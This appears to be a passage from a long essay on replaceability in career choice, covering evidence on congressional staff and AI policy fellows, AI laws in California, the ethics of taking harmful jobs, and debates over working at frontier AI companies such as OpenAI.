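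Even these effects may not come from the staff, since people may choose new employers who resemble their old ones. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan tested links through lower-level staff, who shouldn't affect legislation, and found no effect. They also tested links through senior staff who would move between the two members only in a later Congress. That estimate was 0.027, too imprecise to distinguish from zero or to rule out an effect as large as the one they found for actual shared staff. They therefore advised some caution about calling the result causal. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, members who share personal staff don't consistently vote more alike.

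Kao and Ji also followed staff who moved, using House payroll records for roughly 15,000 staffers from 2016 to 2022, but got a much larger figure. If an office writes more bills after a staffer joins, and the office they left writes fewer, that suggests the staffer was productive. By this method, staff account for at least 40% of the difference in the number of bills between high-output and low-output offices. They account for only 20% to 25% of the difference in how many bills leave committee or pass the House, where committee staff and party leaders have more say.

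These results can be reconciled because the 40% applies to a whole team. The average team has 13 people, so an equal share would be about 3% each. Kao and Ji also found that staff within an office are highly substitutable, so colleagues can make up much of the difference when one person is weak. This suggests that an ordinary staffer is fairly replaceable, at least if the aim is to produce bills.

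The findings on ideology are more encouraging for someone with unusual priorities. Members account for most of the left-right difference between offices, but staff account for about 80% of the differences on less partisan issues. AI looked like one of those issues for a while, and as late as June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat jointly released a draft law on the most advanced models.

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) found in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* that committee chairs and new members of Congress got more done when they had more experienced legislative staff, but the average member did not. A newcomer with strong views on AI may therefore be a worse hire for a committee chair than a runner-up with ten years on congressional staff.

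LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes what happened after the House abolished legislative service organisations, which were groups of members with their own staff, in 1995. The leaders of these groups suddenly lost staff that other members had never had, and they became less effective. But this shows the effect of a post disappearing, and when someone declines a job offer, the post usually goes to the runner-up.

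None of these researchers could compare the person an office hired with the person it would have hired instead. At best, they compared one office's staff with another's.

### Fellows whom Congress doesn't pay

Fellowships add staff beyond an office's fixed headcount at no cost to the office, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. If a fellow hadn't come, the position might have stayed empty or gone to another fellow.

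The best-known program for AI is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to create in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains experts in AI and biotechnology and places them in Congress, agencies and think tanks for one or two years. TechCongress is older and covers technology more broadly. It had placed 140 people in congressional offices by early 2026, with 16 more starting that January, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

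In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to build advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

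Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would push Congress to focus on speculative dangers rather than the bias, misinformation and privacy problems of existing systems. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects in which their funders had a stake, since Open Philanthropy had links to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Within days, Fortune (2023) repeated the story as one of covert influence.

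Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the scheme didn't pursue particular policies, select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said its regulatory ideas would burden the biggest companies most. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said he decided policy himself and senior aides always supervised his fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said his fellow had little to do with AI policy.

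These replies answer the charge of undue influence by suggesting that the fellows had little influence of any kind. If that is right, a fellow who cares about AI risk has little control over their time, like the person in the bottom row of the table, and funders who wanted Congress to take AI risk more seriously got little for their money. Horizon could fairly say that a fellow also does good by helping an office competently carry out what it had already decided to do. But in that case the fellow's priorities hardly matter, and any equally competent expert could do the same good.

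If Horizon does not select for beliefs, as it claims, a fellow who worries about AI risk may well have displaced an applicant who doesn't, which would make that fellow harder to replace. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the scheme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. If many of the first applicants did share that interest, the runner-up for each place was probably much like the fellow chosen, so each fellow was more replaceable than the scheme as a whole.

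Politico couldn't establish what the fellows had changed. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow, whom it later hired, had mostly worked on policy related to a law on semiconductors and science. Nobody outside those offices can say which passages of a bill a fellow wrote, let alone what the bill would have said without the fellow.

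The evidence on careers is also thin. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports more than 50 placements and says that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but that it was too early to judge the effect on careers confidently. TechCongress says that two thirds of its graduates move into public service or nonprofits. Both schemes choose people who already want to work in policy, and some had already started. One TechCongress fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, briefed congressional staff for a think tank before he joined. Without figures for applicants who just missed a place, we can't tell how many fellows would have followed the same careers without the schemes.

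### What an office would do without an expert

There is better evidence that congressional offices lack people who understand AI, and that they give their staff room to shape what happens. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that people in Congress increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. A staffer with such vague instructions largely decides how to spend their time on AI.

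Offices without their own AI experts tend to rely on company briefings, so the alternative to a policy staffer may be a lobbyist. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million, though not all of this was about AI. An expert who can tell when a briefing is misleading is much better than no expert, even if a dozen other people could have done the job.

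Both Zwetsloot and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute would prefer Congress to hire its own experts. Congress used to have some at the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports over 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. If Congress rebuilt a similar office, each fellow would become easier to replace, which would be a good outcome overall.

### Recruiting for the UK institute

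The UK AI Security Institute inherited almost no posts. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government taskforce it grew out of, wrote in September 2023 that the responsible department had employed only one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI models when he arrived that June. The institute could hire from AI companies and universities partly because the government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on training language models from human feedback, left Google DeepMind and became the institute's chief scientist.

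The pay exemption probably did more for the institute than any single appointment. In the formula, it raises the chance that a good runner-up will take the post, so it makes each recruit more replaceable while making the institute much stronger. The officials who won the exemption may therefore have been harder to replace than the researchers it attracted, but there is no public account of how close the government came to refusing.

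The effect of any one recruit is just as hard to estimate. Irving's career shows that the institute could attract somebody senior, but not whom it would have appointed if he had said no. Most of the people it recruited would have done useful research elsewhere, so their moves added less than the full value of their work at the institute.

### A veto and a narrower law

The making of a law is usually better documented than the work of a research institute. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to test it for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned about extinction, was one of the bill's three sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write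 it.

The clearest changes to the bill came from Anthropic, a critic of it. In July 2024, the company wrote to Wiener asking him to drop a proposed new state agency and to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any catastrophe had happened. Wiener largely did both when he amended the bill in August. Other companies had objected to the same provisions, so he might have given them up without Anthropic's letter. But the letter and the amendments are at least on record, whereas the sponsors' staff contributed mostly before anything was public.

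Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Better drafting by Wiener's staff could have prevented the veto only if Newsom's objections were really about the drafting. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, but he was also under heavy pressure from technology companies.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The first bill very probably made SB 53 happen sooner, because SB 53 drew on the advice that the veto prompted.

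Part of SB 53 might have come about anyway. Leading companies had already promised in May 2024 to publish safety plans, and European rules were pushing them the same way. The law mainly added a legal duty to keep that promise, incident reporting and protection for employees. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. That could mean some state would have acted without Wiener, but his earlier bill, SB 1047, had already made the idea familiar.

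If Wiener had never taken up the subject, perhaps no large state would have legislated by 2025. The same claim is much harder to make for any one adviser or advocate, because several groups were ready to help Wiener and the work could have continued if one person had left. The record doesn't show whose idea each provision was, and several people could truthfully say they had pressed for the same one.

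### Being there at the right time

Much of what someone can achieve in a policy job depends on when they hold it. At least two Horizon fellows attended the closed forum on AI that Schumer held for technology executives and senators in September 2023. Horizon had started the year before, so its first fellows were in place when Congress became interested in AI.

The average House staffer holds one job title for 1.3 years. If a real chance to pass an AI law came once every four years, someone who held a post for 1.3 years would be there for it about a third of the time. The runner-up for the job would have been there just as often, so the timing doesn't make the person hired harder to replace. It does make the post less valuable on average than a job whose results don't depend on a vote. A person who stays for four years and learns how Congress works can do more with the chance when it comes.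 Victoria Houed, who worked in the Speaker's office through TechCongress, said she hadn't realised how much hierarchy and length of service mattered there, compared with good ideas.

The chance may also come to nothing. Three years after the forum, Congress had still not passed the licensing system that Blumenthal proposed.

### What a change of government undid

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation. The staff who had built it could still say that a government testing centre existed partly because of them, but they could not count on it to do what they had intended.

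In spring 2026 the administration forced out the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his links with Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that the head of the centre's parent agency would fill in. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) later reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

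Burns's case is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a difference in government because they care about something the next-best candidate doesn't. His background in AI safety may have distinguished him from other candidates, but it was also why the White House didn't want him. An employer can remove someone whose priorities it objects to, and a new government may object to everyone who shares those priorities.

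By September 2026 that risk had grown. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by Trump officials against the movement, including a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". A 2024 survey found that 70% of the movement's members leaned left. An applicant with known links to the movement would probably have struggled to get a post in that administration, and an office that hired one might have found its AI proposals easier to attack. Someone who compares only their own work with the runner-up's would miss this harm to colleagues and allies.

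Hammond thought technical expertise was scarcest on the right, and his think tank trains conservative staff in AI policy. In 2026, a conservative who understood AI, worried about its risks and had no ties to effective altruism was probably much harder to replace than the typical applicant from the movement, because a Republican office would have had few similar candidates.

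## Taking a harmful job because someone else would

If a runner-up would have done most of the good you do in a charity job, the same is true of the harm you do in a harmful one. Some people have concluded from this that taking a harmful job adds almost no harm. 80,000 Hours disowned that conclusion in its 2015 apology, but MacAskill had published a more careful version of it two years earlier.

### MacAskill's Strong Claim

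MacAskill's Strong Claim is that a person who wants to do good often does better to donate from a higher-paid but morally controversial career than from a lower-paid innocuous one. He calls a career controversial if there is typically a strong moral reason against it apart from its overall results. His examples are jobs at petrochemical and arms companies, and wheat speculation that makes prices less stable for the world's poor. He doesn't defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man, drug dealer or child trafficker.

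In MacAskill's main case, Sophie, the graduate from his charity example, can earn more as an engineer at a petrochemical company than anywhere else. The company's carbon dioxide emissions harm everyone slightly. But if she turns the job down, another engineer will take it and probably cause at least as much pollution. Nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks the world's worst-off people would all ask her to take it if they understood this.

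He compares her with Jim, a character in a 1973 essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one other person, who will die anyway. Williams used the case to attack utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. He thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, but objected that utilitarians find the answer too obvious.

The wheat trader is a harder case because she makes different trades than her replacement would, so she harms different people, and some of them are worse off because of her. MacAskill replies that she foresees this harm but doesn't intend it. If she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and she has a reason to take the job even if it pays no more than an innocuous one. If she does as much harm or more, she is like someone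 who bombs an ammunition factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die. That is acceptable only if the good is much larger than the harm, and MacAskill doesn't think it would be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101.

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately mismanaged them, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to the Strong Claim has to explain why Schindler acted well.

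The petrochemical case depends on Sophie doing no more harm than the runner-up, which doesn't fit MacAskill's account of hiring. In his charity example, Sophie is slightly better than the runner-up because the charity selects well. If the petrochemical company selects equally well, hiring her gets it a better engineer and probably more production. MacAskill suggests that she might pollute less because she cares about the climate, but the company will pay and promote her for serving its aims, and her donations depend on her pay. Schindler could run a factory badly because he was in charge, but a junior engineer who deliberately worked badly would probably lose her job.

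### George and the chemical weapons factory

Williams also wrote the classic objection to this way of thinking. In his example, George opposes chemical weapons, and a factory that makes them offers him a job. If he refuses, someone else will take it and work with much more zeal. Replaceability seems to favour accepting, since fewer weapons would then be made. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work violated his deepest moral commitments.

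Williams already assumes that the runner-up is certain to take the job and would do more harm in it, so better evidence about hiring can't answer this objection.

MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but argues that most people who might donate from a controversial career differ from him. Many have no deep commitment against finance or oil, and people choosing a first career are often still working out their commitments. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe petrochemical companies because their employees usually make climate change worse. If she could do more against climate change by working for such a company and donating, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her attitude.

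MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who worked at the cotton firm his father co-owned, in a job he hated, to pay for Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing.

This reply works for people committed to an outcome, such as less carbon dioxide or the end of capitalism. But George may be committed to not making chemical weapons himself, as well as to there being fewer of them. Facts about who would otherwise take the job don't show that the first commitment is mistaken.

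*If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work for Wall Street*, a 2015 post on the Uehiro Centre's Oxford ethics blog, objected that replaceability by itself sets no limit on what a person may do. MacAskill had argued that a morally sensitive person probably couldn't bring herself to pursue a reprehensible career, and that pursuing one would discredit philanthropy. The post replied that many people who do terrible things think of themselves as good, and that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools.

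The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer limit in the comments. He argued that hit men commit gross violations of people's rights, so replaceability is no excuse for them. Traders who keep to the law may cause harm indirectly, but it may be better to blame the whole system for that harm, and for these traders it can matter who would do the job instead. The blogger thought this limit would work in most cases, but imagined ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill alone. If an eleventh were waiting to step in, each of the ten could truthfully say that refusing would save nobody. Parfit's argument that people can act wrongly as members of a group applies here, and most people would agree that all ten are murderers.

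### How much harm is left

Even someone who cares only about consequences should expect to add some harm by taking a harmful job. Kuhn pointed out that a harmful firm that hires everyone good enough would be smaller without you, and so could do less harm. He added that hiring is opaque, since employees don't know what others earn and firms can't judge applicants well. He concluded that nobody should use replaceability as a general reply to the objection that the ends don't justify the means, although he thought other replies could probably defend earning to give.

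Todd replied in the comments that 80,000 Hours had never called a person's net impact in a harmful job zero, only smaller than it appeared. That is hard to reconcile with his admission in 2015 that the charity had used the simple view to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He also estimated in the comments that one more person wanting a job adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, so people can't treat the harm as negligible. His estimate is a good answer to anyone who still holds the simple view, because it implies that if a job does 100 units of harm a year, somebody who joins the field adds between 20 and 80.

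The harm you add by taking a job also depends on what the runner-up would do elsewhere. Suppose you would do 100 units of harm in a post, and there is an 80% chance that the employer would otherwise hire a runner-up who would do 90. If the runner-up would do something harmless elsewhere, taking the job adds 100 − 0.8 × 90 = 28 units. If they would do 60 units of harm at a rival firm, it adds 100 − 0.8 × (90 − 60) = 76. Todd had argued that taking a charity job is more worthwhile because good people who miss out on it often do good elsewhere, and the same reasoning makes taking a job in a harmful industry worse, since the runner-up may do harm elsewhere.

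A larger supply of willing workers also makes harmful work cheaper for employers. MacAskill says that controversial careers can pay more because fewer people want them. Suppose an arms company has to pay each of its 100 engineers an extra $20,000 a year because so many people refuse the work. If enough altruists take these jobs on the grounds that somebody else would anyway, and the extra pay falls to $10,000, the company saves $1 million a year and can hire more engineers. Each altruist also has $10,000 less to give away.

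### The present advice on harmful jobs

MacAskill later helped write much more cautious advice in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?*, first published in 2017. He and his co-authors conclude that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to choose a career whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem larger. They would probably rule out weapons development, whereas MacAskill had called the arms industry merely controversial. They think oil and gas might belong among the jobs to rule out, but haven't looked into it much. They still use Schindler as an example, but now of what may be permissible in an emergency.

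Several arguments against taking a harmful job don't depend on who else would do it. People tend to overestimate the benefits of a plan that requires them to do harm, particularly if they also gain from it. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so even a convinced consequentialist should allow for being wrong. There is also often a harmless job that is almost as good.

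Some harms also fall on the person who takes the job, or on people connected with them. A donor who works in a disreputable industry can damage the effective altruism movement's reputation, while a runner-up with no links to it can't. The job may also damage the donor's character and motivation, and taking it makes the work look more acceptable to others who won't donate.

In his 2013 paper, MacAskill suggests that donors at risk of losing their ideals should publicly promise to give, or even sign a legally binding deed, and that people can try a lucrative job for a year or two to see how they cope. These are useful safeguards against donors keeping the money, but they wouldn't stop them from gradually coming to think that the work was harmless.

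As a rough guide, the later advice allows serious harm if the benefits are about 100 times larger. Strong consequentialists might accept 10 times, and people with stricter principles might want 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. When the ratio is below 100, the advice is to also consider whether one would be using people as a means, whether the people harmed consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

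In one application of this test, somebody earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. The gift is estimated to do as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, and the job to cost the economy perhaps $70,000 a year. The benefits are then about 57 times the harm. If half the harm would have happened anyway, the ratio rises to 114 and the job passes. Replaceability can therefore decide a borderline case, but a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates. Doubling the ratio also wouldn't be enough for a job that does more harm than good to pass.

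### Who else would take a job at an AI company

Many people in AI safety think the leading AI companies are building something that could cause a catastrophe. The same companies employ many of the researchers trying to prevent it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, substantially revised in 2024) concludes that the right choice depends on the person, the role and the company.

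80,000 Hours doubts the argument that so many people apply to these companies that one slightly harmful worker makes no difference. It says that someone who gets an offer is probably better at the work than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. It adds that if you believe the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it yourself, even if someone else would.

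The likely runner-up depends on the role:

| Role | Likely runner-up | What taking the job mostly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Research on more powerful models, sales, marketing, fundraising | An able person who worries little about AI | The company gets a better worker |
| Safety research | Another safety researcher, or nobody if the company drops the post | The quality of the research, or whether it happens |
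| Information security | A good engineer with little interest in AI risk | How well the company protects its models |
| Mixed work such as RLHF | Somebody who would do it to improve the product | How soon it happens, and in what form |

The first row covers most jobs at these companies, and 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding them unless you trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. It quotes one anonymous adviser who was less worried. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only one part in 6,000 to research on making AI more capable. The adviser thought a safety-minded person could learn things there that would be worth far more.

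If progress were proportional to the number of authors, that person's work would bring powerful AI forward by about an hour and a half per year. But a researcher at a leading company probably contributes more than the average conference author. Christiano, for example, estimated his own total effect at a few days. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't say the argument is always wrong.

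For safety research, a person's concern about AI matters less, because the runner-up probably shares it. Training programmes turn away many capable people who would like such a job. Taking the job therefore mainly adds the difference in skill between the person hired and the runner-up, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. Someone can do a lot of good protecting a company's models from theft without caring about AI risk, so a worried engineer adds value in that job only by being a better engineer than the runner-up or by filling a post that would otherwise stay empty. 80,000 Hours says safety, governance and security roles can be very hard to fill.

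Work with both benefits and harms is the hardest to judge. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) still reduces risk, even though it also makes AI more useful and so speeds up the field, but it acknowledges that people strongly disagree about which research does. As in the argument over Christiano's work on RLHF, someone who expects rivals to produce the same result soon afterwards should discount the benefits and the harms equally.

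### The dispute over jobs at OpenAI

In July 2024, these questions led to a public argument about 80,000 Hours' job board. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused OpenAI of recklessness and manipulation. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, but provided far less and disbanded the team when its leader, Jan Leike, left. It also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good there, but thought this took unusual skill and knowledge of the company, and that a job board would mostly attract people who lacked both.

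Conor Barnes, who ran the board, had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But he said the board recommended roles rather than employers, and now listed only security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. He thought the world was better off if OpenAI's models didn't leak, however reckless the company was. He would stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal moved away from safety.

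Raemon replied that OpenAI's job descriptions were poor evidence because the company had broken promises, and guessed with 60% confidence that one advertised alignment job was really about making models more capable.

The commenter JackM defended keeping the listings by arguing that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway. He said there were so many talented machine learning researchers that the person hired would probably be just as able, but less concerned about safety. Raemon answered that OpenAI was good at steering competent people into harmful work, and that getting an offer was evidence of being slightly better at that work than the next person. He still thought the harm from one person joining was close to zero, because of replaceability. His main claim was that OpenAI's safety staff had not been able to change much.

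Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked what difference the listing made, since anyone suited to a safety job at OpenAI had surely heard of the company. Elizabeth thought the board would mostly influence people who were unsure, by making the job look respectable. Kaufman, who defended listing harmful employers in principle, agreed that listing those particular jobs had little value but saw little harm in it either. Elizabeth's objection to the board's usefulness is a good one, but it is weaker for security engineers, who might not think of applying to an AI company.

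80,000 Hours kept the listings and changed its warnings. By August 2024, it told applicants that it didn't necessarily recommend other jobs at OpenAI, and it linked to concerns about doing harm at AI companies and about OpenAI's treatment of staff. Some critics wanted a much stronger warning. Habryka, another commenter, had proposed comparing a job at OpenAI to working for a tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an earlier critic had complained that some of the listed jobs at AI companies looked like lobbying or engineering support. In February 2024, the charity was still defending its decision to list such jobs, saying they were a good career step for some people.

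In late 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, all labelled as safety, policy or security roles. It listed 11 at Apollo Research and five at Redwood Research. 80,000 Hours had announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because it saw the arrival of transformative AI as an emergency. Experienced users will therefore see a higher proportion of jobs at AI companies. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* also listed a $325,000 OpenAI job that year, modelling catastrophic risks, as having a direct high impact.

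### Staying to change decisions

The best argument for working inside these companies is that somebody who worries about AI might change one of the few decisions that could matter enormously. In the forum dispute, JackM conceded that changing OpenAI from within was hard, but thought success "could mean everything", so a small chance of it made working there more valuable than most other jobs.

Suppose that over several years you have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a decision that would do a million units of harm. On average, you would prevent 1,000 units. On a safety team, the person hired instead of you might have had 80% of your chance, so you add 200. In a job building more powerful models, the person hired instead might never have objected, so you add all 1,000, but you also spend those years speeding up AI. Concern about safety is rarest in the jobs that speed up AI the most, so a safety-minded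 person can't simply choose the job where their presence would change the most.

There is little evidence that people who take these jobs change their employers' decisions. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the board was replaced. If directors with the formal power to fire him couldn't keep him out, a single researcher would probably find it even harder to change a major decision. The episode also shows that employees can change one when hundreds of them threaten to leave, though in this case they did so to bring Altman back.

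The better evidence comes from people who left, such as the seven OpenAI staff who resigned in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and started Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more powerful models to safety measures, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt similar ones. That supports resigning, but the founders also created another company competing to build powerful AI, so the net effect is hard to judge.

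80,000 Hours has become less hopeful about influencing AI companies from inside. The 2023 version of its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage of working there. Presenting the revised version on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events over the past year had made them more concerned about these jobs. The revised advice is that an employee can act as part of a company's "conscience", but that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

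### What resigning adds

The replaceability argument implies that a quiet resignation achieves little, because the company will hire somebody else. This assumes that the company wants to fill the post. OpenAI had replaced the leaders of its alignment work twice by 2021, but when Leike and several colleagues left in spring 2024, it dissolved their team. Defenders of staying can argue that such teams survive only while particular people hold them together. Raemon instead concluded that a company willing to break its promise to the team would not have given its members much influence anyway.

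A public resignation can do more, because a replacement can take over the work but can't report what the person who left has seen. Several people who quit OpenAI said they had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly once it was close to building artificial general intelligence. Raemon relied heavily on the accounts of Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee. But he wasn't confident that they wanted everyone else to leave, and some people he knew and respected had stayed.

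People who remained in the industry also disagreed with the idea that nobody should work there. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, rejected the view that the danger of contributing to harmful AI is enough to rule out working in the industry. His colleague Neel Nanda supported the stronger warnings about OpenAI. He said that if a friend wanted to join, he would first mention that the company had been willing to threaten people with the loss of shares they had already earned.

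People who stay at a company and people who leave it both give biased evidence. Those who stay are more likely to believe in the company, and they usually own part of it. Those who leave are more likely to be disillusioned, and until 2024 many who left OpenAI had signed agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreements. 80,000 Hours therefore advises anyone who takes such a job to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit. Outside pressure clearly worked in OpenAI's case, since it dropped the agreements after a public outcry.
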